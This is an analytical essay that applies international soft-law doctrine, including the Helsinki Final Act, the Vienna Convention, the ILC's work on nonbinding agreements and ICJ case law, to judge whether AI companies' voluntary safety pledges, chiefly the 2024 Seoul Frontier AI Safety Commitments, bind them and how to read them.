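# Soft law and good-faith interpretation as ways to judge AI companies' safety pledges

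## The Seoul commitments and the international law they can be compared with

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, after 16 companies had agreed to the text. Four more joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess and limit those risks. Each also promised to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below limits it had set itself. The text includes no penalty for breaking these promises and does not appoint a court or agency to decide whether a company has broken them.

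When a company publishes its safety framework late, rewrites it, or releases a model that critics think it had promised to hold back, people argue about whether that counts as a breach. Governments have long had the same trouble with one another's promises, mostly with no higher authority to settle the matter, and international lawyers have developed rules and practices for dealing with it. Nobody wrote those rules for companies, and some may not carry over, but they are a well-tested place to start.

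### What the companies agreed to

The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names the original 16 companies. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. The press release calls the companies signatories, but the two governments published a list of names under an announcement, with no signature page.

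Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge. Some of its wording was nearly identical to the Seoul text, but it lacked that text's focus on red lines that a model should not cross. The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris. MLex (2025) identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, the last two Chinese.

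Most elements of the Seoul commitments already existed. In July 2023 seven companies, all of which are also on the Seoul list, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* summarises these commitments, which included security testing before release and sharing information with governments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, recounts that several developers began publishing their own protocols for severe risks from September 2023. The British government encouraged this practice around its summit at Bletchley Park that November. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offered companies a menu of practices, including "responsible capability scaling", or tying safeguards to how capable a model has become. At Seoul, 16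 companies promised to publish protocols for severe risks by a set date, which a few were already doing by choice.

Four major developers had already agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024, about a month before the Seoul commitments, that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

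AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the full text. The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with what the text calls "voluntary commitments". They also undertake to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France, which is the only promise with a deadline. METR counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. The companies also affirm a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and helping users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. The text then sets out three "outcomes", divided into eight numbered paragraphs.

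Outcome 1, on managing risk, contains most of the substance. Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and check whether a model has crossed them. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples. In paragraph III, they promise to spell out the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Paragraph IV covers what happens if a model still reaches a threshold, and in paragraph V companies promise to keep investing in all of this.

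Outcome 2, on accountability, consists of paragraph VI, in which the companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs and to assign people and resources to the work. Outcome 3 concerns transparency. In paragraph VII the companies promise to report publicly on implementation, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share fuller information with trusted actors such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could satisfy the literal wording of paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider takes part.

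The strongest promise is in paragraph IV. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a real constraint on paper, but it depends heavily on the company's own judgement, since each company writes its own thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. According to a note at the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which at least counts against thresholds too vague to check.

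The people who announced the promise described it in different ways. The press release of 21 May repeated the words "develop or deploy". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that a day later the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". A company that trained a model above its threshold and kept it in-house would breach the written promise but not the one Donelan described.

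The text also says that, because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve in the future", and that the companies will then "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". How much change this allows is one of the harder questions about the document.

Few supporters of the pledge presented it as sufficient. In the same press release, Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it but said it would obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Singer likewise calls such commitments a floor for consensus and says they don't replace regulation.

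### Soft law and the Helsinki Final Act

Lawyers use the term "hard law" for legally binding rules, such as treaties and statutes. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong even if no court can hear the case. Soft law is a looser category of written commitments, such as codes of conduct, declarations and guidelines, that are meant to guide conduct without binding anyone legally. A political commitment is narrower. It is a promise between states that both sides intend to keep but do not intend to be legally binding.

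In these terms, the Seoul commitments are soft law. They are not strictly a political commitment, because the companies made the promises and the governments only announced them. States made their own promises in separate documents at the same summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a declaration, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed in a ministerial statement to work towards shared risk thresholds.

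The classic example of a political commitment is the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975. Thirty-five states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, negotiated it over two years, and Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev both signed it. It centres on ten principles for relations between the participants, including respect for existing frontiers, a ban on the use of force, and respect for human rights. It is long and solemn, and a casual reader could easily mistake it for a treaty.

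*The Helsinki Final Act* (Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, 1975) shows that states can intend to keep a promise without intending it to be law. Article 102 of the UN Charter obliges UN members to register their treaties with the UN, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. On the closing pages of the Final Act, the signatories declared it "not eligible for registration under Article 102". Finland, the host, drafted a letter to the UN Secretary-General stating that a treaty or international agreement would have been eligible. The signatories also declared in the Final Act "their determination to act in accordance with the provisions".

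The tenth principle contains both kinds of promise. The states will "conform with their legal obligations under international law", and they will "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act. The drafters saw no contradiction in having states promise to implement a document that did not legally bind them.

A nonbinding document can also repeat rules that bind for other reasons. The Helsinki principle against the use of force restates a duty from the UN Charter, so a state that invades its neighbour breaks the law whatever the status of the Final Act. Some documents are only partly nonbinding. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, mentions two codes of conduct against piracy that expressly do not bind the states that adopted them, except for one clause in each.

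People still cite Helsinki because of what happened afterwards. The participants had promised to publish the text at home as widely as possible and to meet again in Belgrade in 1977. Private citizens then made use of the text. New World Encyclopedia's *Helsinki Accords* describes how the Moscow Helsinki Group, an independent organisation, formed to monitor compliance with the human rights provisions, and how similar committees followed. The group could not take the Soviet government to court, but it could compare the government's conduct with a text Brezhnev had signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a more modest exercise of the same kind, a running list of which Seoul companies have published a framework and which have not.

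### The Vienna Convention, the ILC and the ICJ

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets rules for how states make, interpret and leave treaties. Its foundation is the principle *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), which means that a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith. Other articles cover the meaning of disputed words, how much weight to give the parties' later conduct, and the narrow conditions under which a party may leave because circumstances have changed. The Convention applies only to written agreements between states that are governed by international law, so it does not cover the Helsinki Final Act or the Seoul commitments.

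The UN General Assembly set up the International Law Commission (ILC) in 1947 to help develop international law and to codify it, which means turning scattered practice into written rules. The Commission prepared the draft that became the Vienna Convention. Its texts are not law by themselves, but courts and foreign ministries rely on them. In 2023 it took up nonbinding agreements as a topic because states now make so many of them. In *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2025), the French jurist who leads the work, reports that most delegations stressed the subject's practical importance but also insisted that the Commission should not take away the flexibility that makes such agreements useful.

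By the summer of 2026 the Commission had provisionally adopted five short draft conclusions. The definition, as Santalova gives it, covers written agreements between states or international organisations that, "as such", create no rights or obligations under international law. Speaking as chair of the drafting committee, Fife (2026) explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that, under this wording, an agreement without binding force of its own may still matter legally, for instance as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have also signed. The Commission has postponed to later sessions the question of what other effects such agreements can have, which is the part that would help most with AI pledges. Fife also reported that the committee had deleted "other entities" because a reader might take it to include private bodies, which fall outside the topic. The project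 therefore does not cover company pledges.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's court for legal disputes between states. It can decide a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and companies cannot sue or be sued there. Some of its judgments concern documents that one side called binding and the other did not. Forteau points to two, *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* and *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean*. In both, the Court concluded that the agreements were not binding but took care to preserve their role.

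### Why look to this law at all

Most disputes about whether a state has kept its word never get a ruling, because a state can usually stay out of court. Diplomats and lawyers argue them in public, using shared standards for what counts as a fair reading and a good excuse. Those standards might be worth borrowing to judge AI companies' pledges. If a critic says that a company broke its pledge and the company replies that circumstances have changed, they can't settle the dispute without some agreement on what each of them has to show.

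Besides the difference between companies and states, the comparison has another obvious weakness. The Helsinki participants made their promises to each other, each "in its relations with all other participating States", so if one broke a promise, the 34 others were entitled to complain. The Seoul text doesn't specify to whom the companies owe their promises. It could be the two governments, the other signatories or the public, and anyone judging the pledge has to keep that uncertainty in mind.

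Such a judge needs to answer seven questions in order, since it makes little sense to weigh an excuse before knowing what the company promised.

1. What kind of commitment is it? A public statement can be a binding promise, a serious but nonbinding one, or an expression of hope.
2. Which rules apply? The treaty rules are for binding agreements between states, so each one needs a reason before anyone uses it on a company.
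3. What do the words mean? Someone has to decide, for example, whether "deploy" in paragraph IV covers a model that only the company's own staff use.
4. What does later conduct show? If many signatories treat a deadline as flexible and nobody objects, that may say something about what they had agreed to, or it may just mean that many of them broke it.
5. Does an excuse hold? Companies can point to new science or to rivals who made no such promise.
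6. What follows from a breach? Without a court, the answer might be an explanation, a correction or a loss of trust.
7. What will become of the pledge? Some nonbinding commitments harden into law over the years, and others decay until nobody mentions them.

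## Deciding what kind of commitment a pledge is

International lawyers generally accept that an agreement between states is legally binding only if the states intended it to be, as Oscar Schachter noted in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977). That intent was easy to judge for the Helsinki Final Act. Harold Russell, the leading member of the American delegation, observed that the United States attached considerable importance to the text not being a legal commitment, and Schachter found no evidence that any other signatory disagreed. Intent is harder to judge when two governments sign a document and later disagree about whether they meant it to be binding.

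### The ILC's draft conclusions 4 and 5

Two of the ILC's five draft conclusions deal with this problem. Under draft conclusion 4, whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on whether its participants intended it to be. They may state their intention expressly. If they don't, a reader can infer it from other elements, "assessed as a whole", and must do so separately for each agreement.

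Forteau had written of the absence of "any intention", and the drafting committee changed this to "an intention". Fife explained that the singular refers to one intention that the participants share. Under this wording, one side's belief that it was making a treaty is not enough. Fife also conceded that a reader might not always be able to establish a common intention.

Under draft conclusion 5, if an agreement expressly indicates that it is not legally binding under international law, that is "normally sufficient to identify the intention of the participants". Forteau's version used "sufficient" without "normally", and it also covered statements that an agreement *is* binding. The committee narrowed it to disclaimers in the agreement itself. It added "normally" because the rest of a text can contradict its disclaimer. For example, a document might deny that it creates obligations but send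 disputes about those obligations to a tribunal. Santalova also reports a concern that a single sentence should not give participants carte blanche, especially because non-lawyers often draft these texts.

Commission members disagreed about whether a disclaimer creates a presumption that an agreement is not binding, which the other side would then have to rebut. Those who objected said a presumption would conflict with weighing all the indicators together. They also rejected the opposite inference, that an agreement is binding merely because it lacks a disclaimer. Governments are divided too. According to Forteau, Romania and Czechia told the UN General Assembly's legal committee that a clear disclaimer outweighs any other indicator, while Ireland and Cyprus thought it might not settle the matter alone. Greece raised a practical doubt, noting that states increasingly add disclaimers to texts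 that otherwise read like treaties.

The full International Law Commission then provisionally adopted the committee's draft conclusions 1 to 5, together with commentaries, according to its official summary of the meeting, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*. Fife had told members in June that the commentary on draft conclusion 5 would cover the absence of a presumption, the weight a disclaimer carries, and the point that a disclaimer does not automatically rule out analysis of the other elements. The Commission can still revise the conclusions and commentaries.

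Draft conclusion 4 refers to a list of relevant elements that does not exist yet. Forteau is due to propose one in 2027, and Santalova expects it to be indicative and non-exhaustive. For now, anyone who wants to know what counts as evidence of intention has to look at court decisions and foreign ministries' drafting guides.

### What the ICJ has counted as evidence

The ICJ's early approach came from the *Aegean Sea* case of 1978. Greece relied on a communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued after meeting in Brussels. The Court said it must look above all at the document's "actual terms" and the "particular circumstances" in which the two sides drew it up. It found that the communiqué did not commit them to bring the dispute to the Court.

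Sixteen years later, the ICJ applied the same approach to *Qatar v. Bahrain*, a dispute over islands and a sea boundary, and reached the opposite result. In December 1990 the two states' foreign ministers, along with Saudi Arabia's, signed minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes restated earlier commitments and provided for the dispute to go to the ICJ if Saudi mediation had not resolved it by the following May. Bahrain's foreign minister later insisted that he had never meant to make a legally binding agreement. The Court held that it did not need to consider what either minister had intended. Bahrain's minister had signed a text recording commitments his government had accepted, and he could not say afterwards that it was only a political understanding.

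This judgment seems to ignore intention altogether, but Forteau reads it more narrowly. On that reading, the Court refused to consider intentions announced after the event but still considered the intention that the text showed when the ministers signed it. Under either reading, a company accused of breaking a pledge gains little by explaining that it only meant the pledge as an aspiration. A critic likewise gains little by reading more into the pledge than its words support.

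In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the Court agreed with Kenya that a short memorandum of understanding was a treaty, even though governments often choose that title because they don't want a treaty. In the memorandum, each state agreed not to object to the other's submission to a UN body on the limits of its continental shelf. The Court treated a clause on the memorandum's entry into force as a sign that it was binding. It also noted that Kenya had registered the memorandum with the UN and that Somalia had not protested for years. But the Court rejected Kenya's larger argument that the memorandum kept the boundary dispute out of court.

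The document in *Gabon/Equatorial Guinea* (2025) was called a convention, but the Court held that it was not a treaty with the force of law between the two states. Gabon had relied partly on this "Bata Convention" of 1974 to claim three small islands, but it could produce only copies and had first brought the document up in 2003. The two states' conduct in the decades after 1974 did not suggest that they thought they had settled the matter. Several ILC members, including Fife, warned against building too much on this judgment, because the main question was whether the document was a treaty or only a draft of one. Their warning seems right, as the case is better evidence of how the Court treats later conduct than of how to tell a treaty from a political commitment.

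Although one "memorandum" was binding and one "convention" was not, a document's title is still some evidence of whether it is binding. According to a presentation published by the Council of Europe, states sometimes choose a label like "memorandum of understanding" to show that they want something less than a treaty. A few titles are explicit, such as the "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles" on forests that governments adopted at Rio in 1992.

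Forteau identifies three phases in the Court's approach over these decades. The Court first looked at terms and circumstances, then for some years decided cases without stating a method, and since *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* in 2018 has looked for intention in all the evidence. That case, between Bolivia and Chile, also shows the effect of a disclaimer. In one set of minutes, the Bolivian foreign minister stated that the declarations in it created no rights or obligations for either state, and Chile's representative did not contest this. The Court concluded that even a Chilean statement about an obligation to negotiate would not have been part of an agreement between them.

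### The drafters' code

Foreign ministry lawyers use vocabulary to signal whether a text is meant to be binding. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, listed the usual markers in guidelines it adopted in 2020. A treaty typically uses "shall" and calls the states "parties", while a political commitment uses "should" and calls them "participants". Hill (2024), a consultant to the British foreign ministry, adds in the table *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* that treaties have articles in which states "agree", while nonbinding texts have paragraphs in which they "accept", "approve" or "decide". In nonbinding texts, British practice also replaces "shall" with "will", "obligations" with "commitments", and "enter into force" with "come into effect".

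The terminology of a text is a reliable guide to whether it is binding only if the drafters know the conventions. Fife mentioned that the same term can mean different things in different states' practice. The United Kingdom considers a disclaimer unnecessary if the terminology is clear enough, whereas Russia requires one in every international text that is not a treaty. Courts don't treat any single word as decisive. In the *South China Sea* arbitration, the tribunal found the word "agree" in several statements by China and the Philippines, but it appeared among other terms that suggested the documents were political and aspirational. The Inter-American guidelines recommend that drafters prevent such ambiguity by specifying what kind of agreement they have made. If the evidence is inconsistent, the guidelines call for reconciling the objective signs with the participants' shared intention.

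The wording of an AI pledge is a limited guide to what kind of commitment the company meant to make. A treaty lawyer who writes "undertake" knows what the word suggests to other treaty lawyers, but a company's policy team may have picked it because it sounded serious.

### When one party's promise binds it

International law also accepts that a state can bind itself without an agreement. The leading authority is the 1974 *Nuclear Tests* cases, in which Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to rule against French atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear. While the cases were pending, the French president and several ministers stated publicly, including at press conferences and in a speech at the UN, that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these statements bound France. Since this gave Australia and New Zealand what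 they had sought, the Court had nothing left to decide.

The French promise was binding because France made it publicly and intended to be bound by it. No other state had to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The Court based the obligation on good faith, as it would for a treaty. It did not require a particular form of words, and held in a passage that Forteau cites that parties are "free to choose what form they please provided their intention clearly results".

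The weak point is the intention. No French official had said that France was taking on a legal obligation, and critics have long suspected that the ICJ found one because this let it avoid ruling on an awkward case. The Court was more cautious in the *Frontier Dispute* case of 1986. The president of Mali had told a journalist that his country would accept whatever an African mediation commission decided about its border with what is now Burkina Faso. The judges did not treat this as binding. They reasoned that a public announcement was almost the only way France could make a promise to the whole world, whereas Mali could have signed an ordinary agreement with its neighbour and had not.

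In 2006 the ILC condensed this case law into ten Guiding Principles. A public declaration can create legal obligations if it shows the will to be bound. Its effect depends on its content, the circumstances in which the state made it, and the reactions to it. The speaker must have authority to commit the state, which heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always have. The state may address the declaration to one other state or to the whole international community. It takes on only the obligations it has stated in "clear and specific terms". Other principles cover how narrowly to read a declaration when its scope is in doubt, and when a state may revoke one.

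### Is a company's pledge more like a treaty or a declaration?

There is a good case for treating the Seoul text as a declaration rather than an agreement. It does not say who is owed the promises, which would be a serious defect in an agreement but is normal in a declaration to the world at large. It contains no promise in return from the two governments that announced it. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so OpenAI and Mistral commit to different things when they promise to stay below them. The Guiding Principles supply useful questions about such a declaration: whether someone with authority over the company made it, whether it was definite enough for an outsider to tell if the company had kept it, and how governments and rivals reacted.

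The first argument against the comparison is that the Seoul text is closer to a concerted arrangement than to a French president's statement at a press conference. Sixteen companies agreed to the same wording on the same day, and some presumably did so partly because their competitors were doing it too. *Frontier Dispute* also weakens the comparison. Companies routinely sign binding contracts, and they could have used one to bind themselves to the British government on testing or thresholds. Since they didn't, the natural inference is that they preferred not to be bound.

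The Guiding Principles are about states, whereas a company's public promise falls under national law. Under English and American law, a promise is generally unenforceable if nobody gave anything in return, with exceptions for people who have reasonably relied on it. *Nuclear Tests* does not apply to a company's statement, but the statement may still have legal consequences under other laws, such as consumer law.

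A declaration, like an agreement, binds only if the speaker intended it to. A critic who calls the Seoul commitments a binding declaration instead of a treaty therefore still has to explain why the word "voluntary" does not rule out that intention. France, by contrast, had not described its announcement as voluntary or denied that it had legal effect.

The better answer probably differs by document. The Seoul text is a joint commitment, so the questions about common intention suit it. A safety framework that one company writes, publishes and amends by itself is much closer to a declaration, so someone can judge it by the questions in the Guiding Principles without claiming that the answers make it legally binding. A single dispute can involve both documents. If a company publishes a framework with no usable thresholds, the complaint is that it broke the Seoul commitment. If it publishes clear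 thresholds and then releases a model that exceeds them, it has broken both that commitment and its own framework.

### Classifying three AI pledges

The White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence make a fair test because their indicators conflict. Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit (2026) describes it in *'Robust Internal Control'* as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and attributes the phrase "morally binding" to Trump.

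| Indicator | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of status | "Voluntary commitments" | "Voluntary commitments" | Voluntary, according to press reports; "morally binding", according to Trump |
| Main verbs | "Commit to", "intend" | "Undertake", "will", "commit", with some "should" | "Should" |
| Signatures | None on the published text | None; two governments published a list of names | The president and six company heads |
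| Outside checks | Testing by outside experts, with no body to judge compliance | Each company explains what role outsiders have, "if at all" | An external auditor, and a person whom Trump said he would name to oversee it |

None of the three is a treaty, since a treaty needs states or international organisations on both sides. Trump's signature does not change that. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co.* (1952), the ICJ refused to treat a concession contract between Iran and a foreign oil company as a treaty, even though it was formal and binding and a government was party to it. The remaining questions are whether the companies meant to bind themselves legally and, if not, how much they did promise.

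The 2023 commitments are the most consistent in their wording, which describes a serious promise without legal force. The companies call them voluntary and "commit to" a list of practices, and British treaty practice uses "commitments" for promises that are not obligations. The text also includes a clause on duration, which would usually count as a treaty-like feature. The companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect" until regulations on substantially the same issues "come into force". But this clause uses the nonbinding phrase for the pledge and the binding one for the law meant to replace it, whether or not its drafters knew the convention.

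The Seoul commitments mix binding and nonbinding language. Their operative sentence uses "undertake", a treaty term, alongside "voluntary commitments". "Will" is the standard nonbinding substitute for "shall", at least in Britain, but an ordinary reader would take it as a firm promise. "Commit" is ambiguous in the same way.

In 2004, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in case C-233/02. France argued that guidelines on regulatory cooperation between the European Commission and the United States were a binding agreement. The guidelines repeatedly used "should" and "will", but Forteau reports that the judges did not think they needed to work out what those words meant. The two sides had written that they intended to apply the guidelines "on a voluntary basis", and this was enough to decide that they were not binding. If the same reasoning applies to the Seoul text, the word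 "undertake" cannot make it binding, because the text is also described as "voluntary".

The comparison may not be exact, because "on a voluntary basis" described how the two sides would apply the guidelines. "Voluntary commitments" could mean that too, or it could mean only that nobody forced the companies to commit themselves, which is true of most contracts and every valid treaty. The UN General Assembly called its 2007 instrument on forests "voluntary and non-legally binding", and "non-legally binding" would be superfluous if "voluntary" always meant the same thing. So the Seoul text arguably lacks the clear disclaimer that draft conclusion 5 refers to, and one has to weigh everything else as well.

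We can safely conclude that the Seoul commitments are not legally binding. The word "voluntary" is weaker evidence for this than most people assume, but everything else supports it. The text has no signatures, no clause on entry into force and no procedure for disputes, and it allows the companies' approaches to "evolve". Bengio also said that regulation would have to accompany the pledge, which would be an odd thing to say if the pledge already had legal force.

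The verbs in the Seoul text affect how firm a promise each clause contains. A company that "will" publish a framework by a certain summit has promised a specific act, and anyone can check whether it was late. The commitment "not to develop or deploy" a model above its thresholds is worded just as firmly but is much harder to check. But the companies only "should" share fuller information with trusted actors such as their home governments, and it would be a stretch to accuse one of breaking its word because it shared less than it might have. It makes more sense to classify the text clause by clause than to label the whole text a promise or an aspiration.

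The four companies that joined later complicate this slightly. Fife's committee considered basing the test on what participants intended when they adopted a text, and noted that latecomers may not share the negotiators' intention. Nothing suggests that Nvidia and the other three considered the Seoul text any more or less binding than the original 16 did. It is less clear whether they had agreed to publish a framework by a deadline that was only days away.

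The White House Accord shows much stronger outward signs of commitment than the Seoul pledge, but its wording is weaker. A president and six chief executives signed it in public, and it provides for auditors. However, it uses "should", a verb that the Inter-American guidelines associate with nonbinding texts and that in ordinary English is a recommendation more than a promise. A company that "should" have an external auditor and doesn't has fallen short of a standard it endorsed, but it hasn't clearly broken its word.

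Trump's phrase "morally binding" comes close to admitting that the pledge is not legally binding, so it is evidence against an intention to create legal obligations. It is slightly stronger evidence of a firm political promise, but it is only one participant's description of what all seven signed. The ICJ did not let Bahrain's foreign minister play down a commitment after he had signed it, and by the same logic a president cannot strengthen one on behalf of six companies. If the companies' chief executives had repeated the phrase or written it into the text, a critic could fairly hold them to it.

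## Deciding whether treaty rules may be applied to a nonbinding company pledge

These AI pledges are not treaties, so the Vienna Convention does not apply to them. A critic can use its rules only by analogy, and must justify applying rules meant for legally binding promises by states to nonbinding promises by companies. It helps to address the two differences separately, because an answer to one doesn't settle the other.

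### From binding promises to nonbinding ones

Forteau (2024), in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, considers it obvious that the law of treaties does not govern nonbinding agreements as such. He also sees no argument for holding a state legally responsible when it breaks one. Lawyers do dispute whether some treaty rules can still guide people who have to read, amend or leave these agreements.

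In a 1986 article that Forteau quotes, Anthony Aust, a former legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, called it "obviously sensible" to apply certain treaty rules to nonbinding documents by analogy. Officials who work with a nonbinding memorandum still disagree about what a clause means or whether a later exchange of letters changed it. Treaty lawyers have worked on such questions for a long time, so there is little point in starting again.

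The US government has taken a much stricter line. It held, in a statement that Forteau takes from a 1994 article on American and British practice, that international law does not govern political undertakings and that "there are no applicable rules pertaining to compliance, modification, or withdrawal". This is hard to dispute as an account of the law, but anyone who argues by analogy already accepts that the rules don't apply by their own force. The government also accepted that a state has promised to honour such an undertaking until it extricates itself, and that it may face a political response if it doesn't. That presupposes some way of telling whether the state has honoured it.

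Jan Klabbers, a professor of international law in Helsinki, raised a more basic objection in *The Redundancy of Soft Law* (1996), where he argued that there is no middle category between law and non-law. Legal rules can already be vague or precise, weighty or trivial, so lawyers don't need half-binding rules to express nuance. He thought courts end up treating supposedly soft texts either as law or as something else. On this view the Seoul commitments are not law, and treaty vocabulary might make them seem more authoritative than they are. That warning is fair, but Klabbers was arguing against an intermediate kind of legal force. A critic can use the Vienna Convention's method of reading a text without claiming that the text has legal force.

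Another worry is that applying treaty rules to nonbinding promises will discourage people from making them. In *Statement on the First Report on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Oyarzábal (2024), an Argentine member of the International Law Commission, urged "extreme caution" in drawing on treaty law. He repeated a colleague's comparison with Coke Zero, which people drink because it doesn't make them gain weight; if it did, they might as well drink the original. Governments likewise choose nonbinding agreements to avoid the effects of a treaty, and might stop using them if lawyers attached those effects anyway.

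Two years later, he had partly changed his mind. In *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Oyarzábal (2026) conceded that these agreements can have indirect legal effects. But he remained reluctant even to examine whether treaty rules on adoption, amendment, interpretation, suspension or termination might apply to them by analogy, because he thought this risked blurring the line between binding and nonbinding agreements.

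His worry about incentives also applies to AI companies. If critics treat every phrase of a voluntary pledge like a treaty clause, company lawyers will make the next pledge vaguer or advise against signing one at all. That is a good reason not to attach consequences the companies never accepted. It is a much weaker reason not to check whether they did what they said, because a pledge that nobody may check is of little use even to a company that hopes to earn trust with it.

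One of Oyarzábal's arguments suggests how treaty rules could be applied to nonbinding pledges. Certain norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, are so fundamental that states may not depart from them by agreement, and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with one. Oyarzábal agreed that these norms also limit nonbinding agreements, but he attributed this to the fact that they bind states in everything they do, not to Article 53. More modest treaty rules may likewise express ideas that hold for promises in general, and a critic can then rely on those ideas without relying on the treaty.

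Schachter took a position between Aust's and the American one. In his 1977 article, he accepted that international law does not govern nonbinding agreements, but he did not think states were therefore free to ignore them. In his view, if a state fails to keep a political commitment, the other states may raise the failure with it, and it can't reply that the matter is purely its own business. He also thought states owed each other good faith in carrying out these commitments.

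The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and practitioners, considered the same subject in 1983. Its rapporteur, Michel Virally, objected to judging a text only by whether it creates obligations. According to a passage Forteau quotes, a text may have other legal effects, such as authorising conduct or confirming an existing situation. Forteau also cites Virally's conclusions on whether good faith extends to nonbinding commitments and on the duty to settle disputes about them peacefully.

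Forteau did not take a side. He warned against an "overly deductive approach", which rules out arguing that treaty rules must apply to nonbinding agreements because these resemble treaties, or that the rules cannot apply because the agreements differ in nature. He wanted the Commission to look at practice, case law and scholarship instead. One of his examples is a clause declaring that an agreement is not legally binding. The clause must itself have some legal effect, or it would achieve nothing, so it would be wrong to deduce that no part of a nonbinding agreement ever has legal effect.

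This method has little material to draw on. Forteau expected practice and case law to be scarcest on this part of the topic, and what exists can be hard to interpret. When the Inter-American Juridical Committee surveyed governments in the Americas, every response on the point was reported as denying that a nonbinding agreement could have legal effects. Forteau found the five responses cited for this more nuanced, because some denied only *binding* effects. The ILC was still divided in 2026. Santalova recounts that some members found the idea of legal implications paradoxical, while others replied that nonbinding agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum.

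Forteau's caution makes sense for a body that has to state what the law is. Someone judging an AI pledge needs only a fair way to decide whether the company kept its word. For that purpose, Aust and the US government are both right. Treaty lawyers' reasoning can help establish what a company promised and whether it delivered, but breaking a pledge doesn't have the legal consequences of breaking a treaty.

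### What good faith can add

Honesty matters in any promise, which could be a reason to apply treaty rules on good faith to a pledge, but the ICJ has limited the principle's legal effect. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (1998), Nigeria complained that Cameroon had secretly prepared to take their border dispute to the Court while keeping up normal diplomatic contacts. The Court repeated, in words that Forteau quotes, that good faith governs how states create and perform legal obligations, but is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". Because no other rule required Cameroon to warn Nigeria, good faith did not require it either.

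The same limit applies to critics of AI companies. The Seoul text contains no promise to give governments advance notice of a new model. If a company releases one without warning, people may reasonably find this inconsiderate, but they can't call it a broken promise by appealing to good faith, because the promise has to be in the text first.

The ICJ's statement leaves open what good faith requires when a promise isn't legally binding. In 1949 the ILC drafted a declaration on the rights and duties of states that tied good faith to obligations from treaties and other sources of international law. Lawyers have regularly asked since then, as Forteau notes, whether good faith should extend to nonbinding commitments, though not in order to make them binding. *Nuclear Tests* doesn't answer the question either, because the Court there used good faith to explain why France had to keep a promise that,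 in the Court's view, France had meant to be legally binding.

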